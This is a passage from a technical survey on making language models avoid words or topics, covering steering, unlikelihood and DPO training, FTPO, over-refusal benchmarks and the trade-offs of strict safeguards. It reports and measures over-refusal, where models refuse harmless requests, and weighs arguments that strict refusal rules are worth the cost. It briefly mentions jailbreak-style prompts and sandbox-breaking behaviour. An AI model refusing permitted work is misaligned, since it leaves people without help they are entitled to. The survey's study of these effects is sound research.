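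The gap between people and models should not be attributed entirely to enforcement. Some of the models' descriptions had nothing to do with the target. For "semolino" (semolina), the steered Gemma described a small hard bump on the skin, and the blocked Gemma described a drop of salty liquid. Gemma may not have known the word well enough to describe it even without restrictions. People guessed only from restricted descriptions, so their results can't show how much of the failure came from the restrictions.

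### How much steering a model can take

Steering also has a strength setting, and Goyal, Rathi and colleagues tested the effects of increasing it in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025). They looked for features that respond to profanity and insults in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They then subtracted the direction of one such feature from the activations at every token. Toxic language is a broader target than one word, and it was identified by a classifier, so the boundary between toxic and acceptable text wasn't exact.

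Stronger steering made both models less toxic, but at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in most settings. Goyal and colleagues couldn't tell whether this difference arose because Gemma is larger or because the two models' autoencoders were different types.

Steering only when a toxic feature became active preserved much more of GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. This design seems more promising for a narrow prohibition because it doesn't steer the model when the forbidden subject doesn't come up.

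Scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, even at the highest strength. The largest drop was about six percentage points, for GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Goyal and colleagues infer that the models kept their knowledge and that GPT-2's incoherence came from choosing poor replacement words. That is plausible, but the benchmarks mostly test whether a model can choose among given answers. A model can do that without being able to write a sentence, so someone who looked only at these scores would have missed that GPT-2 could no longer write usable text.

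Steering can also suppress offensive words while still letting the model discuss them. Goyal and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. When they steered only at tokens that activated a toxic feature, the model gave much the same explanations as before but garbled or censored some of the offensive words. They judged this by reading a few answers, which is weaker evidence than the toxicity scores.

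## Training a model not to say a word

A block or a steering program has to run every time the model writes. Training changes the weights once, and afterwards the model runs at normal speed without a list of forbidden tokens. In the Purple Problem, DPO removed "purple" from every test answer, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure what else it changed. Some side effects follow from softmax, which makes probabilities add up to one, so lowering one raises others.

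### Pushing one token down

Let *r* be the forbidden token and *p*(*r*) its probability at some point in a text. The most direct method is to minimize log *p*(*r*), which runs ordinary training in reverse. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the effect of one step of size *η*, if training could move each logit freely:

logit of *r* falls by *η* · (1 − *p*(*r*))

logit of any other token *j* rises by *η* · *p*(*j*)

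The tokens that were already likely therefore gain the most. The push on *r* also gets stronger as *r* becomes less likely, from 0.36*η* at a probability of 64% to 0.99*η* at 1%. Because log *p*(*r*) can fall indefinitely, the loss has no minimum and training has no natural stopping point.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss that does have one. Unlikelihood training minimizes −log(1 − *p*(*r*)), which gives these changes:

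logit of *r* falls by *η* · *p*(*r*)

logit of any other token *j* rises by *η* · *p*(*r*) · *p*(*j*) / (1 − *p*(*r*))

This push weakens as the word becomes less likely, and the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the word's probability is zero. Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most likely token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalized words that had already appeared and, at every step, added the ordinary loss on the correct next word so that the model also kept learning what to write.

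The next table shows the result of applying both losses, without that extra term, to the paint question from the opening section, with *η* = 1. The last column shows the result of blocking "purple", which is the smallest possible change for a one-token answer.

| Token | Before | Log *p*(*r*), 1 step | Unlikelihood, 1 step | Log *p*(*r*), 10 steps | Unlikelihood, 10 steps | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
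| purple | 64.4% | 51.3% | 40.4% | 0.00% | 5.8% | 0% |
| violet | 23.7% | 34.1% | 43.4% | 99.96% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| a | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.04% | 9.3% | 24.5% |
| brown | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 0.01% | 2.7% | 9.0% |

Unlikelihood training moves further in the first step than minimizing log *p*(*r*) because it pushes the word's probability down harder whenever that probability is above 50%. It then slows down, and after ten steps "purple" still has a probability of 5.8%. By then, minimizing log *p*(*r*) has eliminated "purple" but has also nearly eliminated "a" and "brown". Its KL divergence is 2.07 bits, although obeying the rule requires only 1.49.

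After six steps "purple" is already below 0.1%, and the other four do little except raise "violet" from 97.7% to 99.96%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a token that is already very unlikely, that token's probability barely changes, and nearly every other token loses probability to the most likely one. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it using only a softmax, without a neural network, and proposes taking smaller steps whenever the token being pushed down is already unlikely.

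### How the change reaches other text

A real model computes its logits for the paint question from weights that it also uses for every other text, so a training step that lowers the logit for "purple" in one sentence can change predictions in unrelated ones.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, measured how suppressing tokens in one context affects their prediction in others. To stop OLMo-7B from reproducing memorized passages, they edited a few neurons to lower the scores of particular tokens in each passage. They then tested the edited model in other contexts where the unedited model had correctly predicted the same tokens. With at most five neuron updates per passage, the edits damaged 19.3% of these predictions, while scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. With 20 updates,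 the damage rose to 53.3%, and the share of passages that could still be recovered fell from 24.5% to 2.1%.

Some of this spread would be welcome under a word ban, since the rule forbids the word everywhere. It becomes harmful when the token is also part of other words, as "pur" is in "purchase". The benchmarks in this experiment would have shown almost no sign of this harm.

Broad training does have one advantage over narrow edits, which is that it is harder to get around. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) compares changing a fact with MEMIT, a localized editing method, and changing it by training all of a model's weights. Splitting words into different tokens got around the change at a rate of 0.32 after MEMIT and 0.08 after full training. But full training also altered neighboring knowledge 5.2 times as much.

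### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO seems safer than pushing a word down, because each training pair also contains an answer the model should prefer. But its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers:

*L* = −log *σ*(*β* · (*Δ*⁺ − *Δ*⁻))

Here *Δ*⁺ and *Δ*⁻ are the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since training began, and *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer's log probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 10, the gap widens by 8 and the loss falls. The model now gives both answers less often, and the lost probability has gone to other answers that may not appear in the training data.

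Several research groups had noticed that training a model to prefer one response over another can make the preferred response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and looked for the cause. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-token answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. That was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

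Softmax alone can't explain why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. For one-token answers, the sum in the softmax formula cancels out of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so DPO pushes the preferred logit up, pushes the rejected one down by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. If training could move each logit independently, the preferred answer would always become more likely.

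The explanation lies in the shared computation. A model scores a token by multiplying the token's own list of numbers with a list that represents the text so far, entry by entry, and adding up the results. To widen the gap, DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Take an invented example with lists of two numbers:

| Token | Its list | Change in logit when the text's list moves by (0, −2) |
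|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 3) | −6 |
| Yes | (−2, −1) | +2 |

"No" has gained 4 relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained 4 relative to "No". The subtraction cancels whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, so nothing in the update favors a negative answer. Real training also changes the tokens' own lists, which helps the preferred token, but Razin and colleagues found that this often isn't enough. They show that the preferred answer's probability tends to fall more when the model represents the two answers similarly.

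The same thing happened with longer answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the fall, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.

The obvious training pair for a word ban is two copies of a sentence, one with "violet" and one with "purple". Such pairs isolate the forbidden word, but they may also be the most likely to cause displacement. Nobody appears to have tested this on the Purple Problem.

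Later work has found the problem outside the training examples and reduced it somewhat. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers also falls on held-out test data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one example worked as intended and hardly affected unrelated answers, but it also raised the likelihood of answers with a similar meaning. These side effects could add up over a large dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a DPO-style loss must meet to limit the decline in likelihood. Its own loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and stayed competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

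### Training away thousands of phrases

The most detailed comparison of training with blocking comes from Paech and colleagues, who built the backtracking sampler. They wanted to remove "slop", the words and phrases that models use far more often than people do. They had Gemma-3-12B write 2,000 stories and compared its word frequencies with those in human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the model's stories as in the human writing. They used such comparisons to draw up lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns to ban.

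They compared the sampler with three other methods. Token banning masks the first token of every pattern on the list. The other two, DPO and a new method called final token preference optimization (FTPO), train the model on examples that the sampler collects. Each example contains a story up to the point where a banned pattern began, the token that began it, and several plausible alternatives to that token. If the story reads "Once upon a time, Princess" and the rejected token is "Elara", the alternatives might include "Nadia" and "Freya". DPO uses only one alternative per example, while FTPO uses them all.

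FTPO adds up three losses, each of which guards against a different kind of damage:

*L* = *L*(preference) + *λ*₁ · *L*(target) + *λ*₂ · *L*(rest)

The preference loss raises each alternative's logit above the rejected token's. For an alternative whose logit leads by *Δ*, the loss is log(1 + exp(*m* − *Δ*)), multiplied by a weight that shrinks to zero as *Δ* approaches the margin *m*. With the default margin of 2, the loss stops widening the gap once the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Minimizing log *p*(*r*), the rejected token's log-probability, has no such stopping point.

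The target loss limits how far the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives can move from their original values. Small changes carry no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Without this loss, training could satisfy the preference loss with needlessly large changes.

The loss on the other tokens penalizes any change to their logits. If those logits stay fixed, the tokens keep their relative probabilities, as they do when a program blocks a word. Paech and colleagues penalize changes in logits rather than probabilities because suppressing a common token has to change the other probabilities, and penalizing that would change unrelated logits to compensate. But the penalty applies only at the position where each training example ends, so nothing in the loss directly prevents damage to the model's arithmetic or to its writing of a different kind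 of story.

The next table shows results for the two trained methods on Gemma-3-12B. Suppression is the reduction in how often the banned patterns appear. It isn't one minus the violation rate, because a long story could still contain several banned patterns after 90% suppression. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set to 100.

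| | Suppression | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
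| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

The sampler suppressed every pattern at full strength and scored slightly above the original model on writing quality, but it reduced generation speed by 69–96%, as described earlier. With 8,000 patterns, token banning's writing-quality score fell to 28 out of 100, and its stories contained severe repetition, spelling errors and incoherent passages. Paech and colleagues report MMLU and GSM8K scores only for the trained models.

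The fairest comparison between FTPO and DPO is at 8,000 patterns, where their suppression rates are only two points apart. DPO lost 13 points of writing quality, while FTPO lost almost none. The difference was larger in very long stories. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the original model's stories 51.3, the FTPO models' between 47.5 and 52.3, and the DPO models' between 26.9 and 36.6.

DPO's quality loss depends heavily on its settings, however. The main comparison uses a *β* of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising *β* to 1 kept the loss below 1%, but suppression was only 74.7%. FTPO did better, reaching 94.4% on the same list with a similarly small loss. Still, a developer who could accept 75% suppression could use DPO without badly damaging the model's prose.

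Models trained with either method scored worst on MMLU and GSM8K with the shortest list and best with the longest. Forbidding more phrases shouldn't improve a model's scores, so some of these differences probably come from noise or details of the training runs. FTPO's loss of about three points on MMLU with 2,000 patterns is therefore weak evidence that the model lost knowledge.

Paech and colleagues also tested FTPO with parts turned off or weakened. When they set the margin so high that the push never stopped, suppression reached 98.2%, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Without the target loss, suppression was 94.5% and quality 39.7. When they made that loss eight times as strong, quality was 69.7 but suppression fell to 55.9%. They didn't test FTPO without the loss on the rest of the vocabulary, so that loss's contribution is unclear.

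The method needed adjusting for other models. Mistral-Small-3.2 reached 89.5% suppression on a list of 1,000 patterns, and its quality score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged. Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which limited the quality loss to about one point but achieved only 66.4% suppression.

### Why the forbidden words matter

All the patterns were banned because the model overused them. Removing them could improve the writing, especially as rated by the GPT-5 judge, which scored repetition directly. A method might make a story lose three points through awkward substitutions and gain three through the removal of clichés, and the table would show no drop in quality. The sampler's above-average score suggests that such gains are real.

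FTPO's nearly unchanged quality is therefore poor evidence that suppressing a word does no harm. The comparison with DPO is more reliable, because both methods removed a similar share of the same patterns, which should have improved quality by about the same amount. DPO may even have done more damage than the 13 points in the table.

Developers have since applied FTPO to "doom loops", in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes training an early version of a small model to avoid the tokens that begin such loops. The share of looping answers on hard math and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%, and benchmark scores rose. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-focused models, reports using the method on six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Looping fell from 13.8% to 1.2% on average,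 and the 7B model gained about two points on Arabic benchmarks. These gains have the same problem as the earlier results, because a looping model never reaches an answer, so stopping the loop raises the score even if training does some harm elsewhere. The results do show that FTPO can work on very large models without obvious damage.

Suppressing a model's favorite words can also create new favorites, as with "violet" in the paint example. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines the names in 44,782 stories from 20 models, including a Gemma model trained with FTPO. That model used its banned names less, but other names became more common.

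Mozo Quesada and colleagues give more detailed figures for a simpler method, a prompt that listed each model's 20 favorite names and told it not to use them. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, and most of the remaining repetition came from new favorites, such as "Hemlock", which Gemma used 44 times. This is a large improvement overall, although the researchers write that the new names were as heavily concentrated as the old ones. The clearer drawback was that the names became less natural. The share of characters with a name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A test that counted only the banned names would have missed this change. These figures come from a prompt, so they don't show that FTPO has the same effect.

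A cleaner test would ban a neutral word, one that the model uses about as often as people do and whose absence doesn't make readers think better of a text. "Purple" is probably such a word. Any loss of quality would then come from the rule or the training. To repeat the Antislop comparison, researchers could list 2,000 phrases that Gemma uses at a normal rate and train the model to avoid them in the same way. If FTPO's quality score stayed the same on that list too, there would be much stronger evidence that it does little damage.

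Suppressing a single word would need its own experiment, because a long list spreads the training over many tokens. The *Jais 3* developers sampled fewer examples of the most common rejected tokens so that none would dominate. If "purple" were the only word to suppress, every example would reject some form of it. That might do less damage because fewer predictions need to change, or more because thousands of examples push on the same few tokens.

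No published work from 2026 appears to have run this test with a trained model. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the choice of word matters. Suppressing words with little bearing on the reasoning raised accuracy, while suppressing words the reasoning depended on lowered it in every setting.

The memorized passages in the experiment by Hakimi and colleagues weren't chosen for bad writing, so they are closer to neutral. When the researchers applied the edits cumulatively, 50 edits with the smaller budget did little general harm. After 100, the model was much worse at predicting ordinary text, and its accuracy on one commonsense test had fallen by 14.8 points. The damage also varied greatly with the order of the edits. FTPO trains on all its examples together and limits how far the logits move, so it may avoid this buildup.

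## Finding refusals that spread to harmless requests

To keep a model away from a subject, developers usually collect forbidden requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to give that reply. Nothing in a pair marks which part of the request made it forbidden. Suppose one request is for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but training makes a refusal more likely after every part of the request, including "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. The model may then refuse to help with an honest video.

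*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls such harmless cues refusal triggers. A trigger can be a word, a way of asking or a whole situation. Under the purple rule, triggers would make the model refuse to explain why purple carrots stain your hands or how lilac differs from lavender.

### XSTest and its successors

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that later work built on. It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. The researchers labeled the models' replies by hand.

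Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part when it ran with its original system prompt, a standing instruction that emphasized safety. Asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Removing the system prompt mostly affected harmless questions: outright refusals fell from 38% to 14% for safe questions, but only from 99.5% to 97.5% for unsafe ones. A safety prompt was more useful for Mistral's 7B model, where outright refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% for unsafe questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% for safe ones.

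Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word like "kill" without working out its meaning in context. Newer models hardly ever make this mistake on XSTest. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of test prompts to six commercial models in August 2026. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only when two AI judges agreed. The next table shows refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts and on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts.

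| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocks by a separate classifier | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
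| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest can no longer distinguish between these models, but they still refuse harmless requests in newer prompts. Refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard are much higher than ordinary users would see, because it consists of the harmless prompts that strong models were most likely to refuse.

Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful prompts than any other model, and more harmless ones too. GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 with its classifier both stopped about 94% of the harmful prompts, but Opus 5 stopped fewer of the harmless ones, by two percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard and eight on FalseReject. Nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from the classifier, so retraining the model would have removed only a small part of them.

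Refusals meant for dangerous biology requests can spread to harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no biology prompts of any kind. The rates for harmless prompts are based on only 12 prompts, each sent five times. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Haiku also declined none of the 100 sequences that stood in for toxins, so its results aren't evidence that it can tell the two apart.

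Some of this breadth may be deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers for its Fable models block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a rule is that broad, refusing a harmless biology question results from how the rule is defined rather than how it is enforced.

### Tracing refusals to the training data

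Xue and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmless requests because those requests resemble the harmful ones in their training data. They asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then write a version that kept those events and removed the harm. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the cleaned version, they tried again. One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The cleaned version asked how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

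GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned request at three levels. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every element. Level 2 could drop one element, and Level 3 could drop several, leaving only a question about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment".

The training balanced two losses:

*L* = *α* · *L*(harmful requests, refused) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(harmless requests, answered)

When *α* was 1, the training data contained only refusals. The next table shows how often two models refused the harmless requests. The Llama 3 model had already been modified to refuse very little. In Llama 2's training data, each refusal followed a short agreeable opening, which was meant to make refusals harder to bypass.

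| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.2 | Llama 2 before | *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned version | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

A model trained only on refusals refused nearly everything here, regardless of resemblance, so the columns for *α* = 0.2 are more informative. Changing the wording reduced refusals by less than a point, while dropping several elements reduced them by 26 points in Llama 3. These models seem to have reacted more to the situation in the request than to its exact words, although the rewrites kept many of the important nouns. Part of the fall in Llama 2 has another cause, because even before training it refused the cleaned versions far more often than the Level 3 ones.

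The model's activations fit the same explanation. Xue and colleagues compared the activations for everyday requests from Koala, a collection of dialogues, with those for the cleaned versions. Requests that Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the cleaned versions than requests it answered did. This correlation doesn't show that the closeness caused the refusals.

Resemblance to harmful requests can't explain every refusal. When the harmless half of the training data came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of the school math problems in GSM8K and 99.1% of a set of database questions. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous, but that doesn't explain the math refusals. The model may instead have learned to answer only requests that looked like Alpaca's.

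### Tying refusals to one keyword

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, come closest to an exact test of whether a single word can trigger refusals. They divide a typical refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. They started with a training set of 256 harmful requests answered with reasons alone. They then made five variants with the same requests, one each for the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each variant, they added the stock statement only to answers where the request contained the chosen word, which was about 51 of the 256.

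An AI judge decided which replies were refusals, and it counted answers with disclaimers among them.

Kim and Kim trained four open models with seven to nine billion weights on each variant and asked them 50 harmless questions per keyword. The next table shows the share of these questions answered, averaged over the four models.

| Word in the harmless question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to this word | Stock refusals tied to another word |
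|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 78.0% | 63.0% | 76.4% |
| kill | 74.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| money | 53.0% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| steal | 56.0% | 33.0% | 48.6% |
| shoot | 84.5% | 71.0% | 82.0% |

Refusals depended mostly on whether a question contained the keyword. Tying stock refusals to a word reduced the rate at which models answered harmless questions containing it by an average of 17 percentage points, and the rate fell for every word in every model. About 51 examples were enough to cause the drop.

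Some refusal also spread to questions containing the other four words. Answers to these fell by an average of 6 points, though Kim and Kim call performance on them "comparable". Half of that loss was on "money" questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers to those questions fell from 60% to 42% in each of the four variants that targeted another word, and to 36% in the one that targeted "money". Targeting "money" therefore accounts for only 6 of the 24 points lost in that last variant. Without the money questions, the average loss on words that weren't targeted was 3.5 points.

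The baseline could explain some of this. All five variants of a model share one baseline, so if it happened to answer a few more money questions than usual, every variant would appear to answer fewer by comparison. Alternatively, any stock refusals in the training data may make a model more cautious about borderline questions, and the models were already least willing to answer those about money. Adding the statement to 51 randomly chosen replies would help distinguish these explanations, but Kim and Kim didn't try it.

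### Remedies and what they cost

If harmless features of forbidden requests cause over-refusal, developers can train the model to answer requests that share those features. Xue and colleagues did this by using their cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless half of the training data. They needed only 248 examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. They tried this with ordinary supervised training and with reinforcement learning, using PPO. The results for Llama 3 were:

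| | Koala requests refused | Math problems refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Supervised, with Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Supervised, with cleaned requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement, with Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement, with cleaned requests | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

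Training on the cleaned requests greatly reduced over-refusal, but under both training methods the models then refused fewer harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their level before training. That is true of the Koala requests under reinforcement learning, but under supervised training all of Llama 3's refusal rates on harmless requests stayed above their levels before training.

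Two rows have nearly the same rate of harmful answers, about 8%. In those rows, supervised training with cleaned requests refused far fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts than reinforcement learning with Alpaca did, but three times as many everyday prompts. The better method depends on which requests users send.

The harmless examples also had to closely resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the Level 2 and Level 3 rewrites instead, it refused 55% and 60% of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is unreliable, so all these figures are somewhat uncertain.

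As a remedy, Kim and Kim leave out the stock refusal and train models on the reasons alone. When asked for help blowing up a house, a model trained this way begins by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous. The next table shows their results, averaged over the same four models. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two sets of harmful requests.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | XSTest refused | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
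|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 57.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 49.0% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Reasons only | 30.3% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 23.3% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

Dropping the stock refusal and training only on the reasons nearly halved over-refusal, but raised the rate of harmful answers by one to three percentage points. On four further tests, some of which used prompts written to get around refusals, models trained on reasons alone did slightly better than those trained on both. The method also worked with more data. With 2,048 harmful requests instead of 256, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of XSTest after training on reasons, but only 16% after training on stock refusals alone.

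The most surprising result is that adding "Thank you for asking!" raised over-refusal from 30% to 49%, even though the phrase contains no hint of refusal. If any fixed opening appears only in replies to harmful requests, the model may learn to produce that opening after a dangerous-sounding word, and the opening then leads to a refusal. Varying the wording of the stock refusal helped some models, but none did as well as with reasons alone.

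All of these models began without instruction training, and their absolute refusal rates are high. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest under the same judge, more than any version that Kim and Kim trained from the base model. It gave harmful answers at similar rates. Developers with more data and more elaborate training can evidently do better, though Meta hasn't published enough about its training to show which part was responsible.

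Other remedies change the model's activations or its choice of tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains the model, before it learns any refusals, to represent toxic prompts differently from prompts that only look toxic, and reports less over-refusal with safety preserved. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) observes that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that could begin a real answer are still among its candidates. Its method adjusts the probability of refusal tokens as the model writes. On average, this cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correctly labeled requests refuse harmless ones.

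A company that uses a separate classifier can narrow what triggers it. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop includes any harmful requests that the new version no longer blocks, so it doesn't measure over-refusal by itself.

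### When over-refusal is worth the price

Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model much safer, because refusing a safe question doesn't obviously cause harm. Their example is a question about staging a massacre for a television show. A model that refuses it is less useful to screenwriters, but users also can't get dangerous instructions just by claiming they are for a story.

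Anthropic made this choice with Claude Fable 5, which has the same hacking abilities as a model the company had judged too dangerous for general release. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" switched a user to a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi estimates that the safeguards interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. He defends them, arguing that Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without them and users would have had the weaker model for every request.

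A simple calculation shows when a stricter rule pays. Take an invented case with a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | 60 | 1%, or 9,999 |
| Strict rule | 90 | 5%, or 49,995 |

The strict rule prevents 30 more violations and wrongly refuses 39,996 more requests, which is about 1,333 for each violation prevented. It is worth adopting only if one violation does more harm than 1,333 wrong refusals. In general, the strict rule is better when

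*h* · *Δv* · *V* > (1 − *h*) · *Δr* · *C*

where *h* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *Δv* is the fall in the share of those that succeed, and *Δr* is the rise in the share of harmless requests refused. *V* is the harm from one violation and *C* the harm from one wrong refusal.

Help with a biological weapon could easily meet this condition, but a stray "purple" would not, since it probably does no more harm than a wrong refusal. The answer also depends on how common dangerous requests are. If they made up 1% of the total instead of 0.01%, the strict rule would cause only about 13 wrong refusals per violation prevented. That is a reason to measure *Δr* on ordinary requests, because refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard would make almost any strict rule seem to cause too many wrong refusals.

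The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what the user gets instead. Fable passes blocked requests to another model, so most people still get an answer. If passing a request on does a tenth as much harm as refusing it outright, the threshold in the invented case falls from 1,333 outright refusals to about 133. The strict rule also helps less when attackers keep trying. If each of the 100 dangerous users can try 50 times, with the same independent chance of success each time, more than 99 of them will succeed under either rule, so the extra refusals will stop almost none of them.

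thezvi defends Fable's safeguards but writes that Anthropic should work toward interrupting only 1% of requests, and then 0.1%. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

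## Removing a topic or a fact and checking related knowledge

A model trained to refuse questions about a subject still has the knowledge, and a well-chosen prompt may extract it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The weights that encode a forbidden fact also help to encode others, so the main danger is that unlearning also removes related knowledge the model should keep.

### How unlearning works

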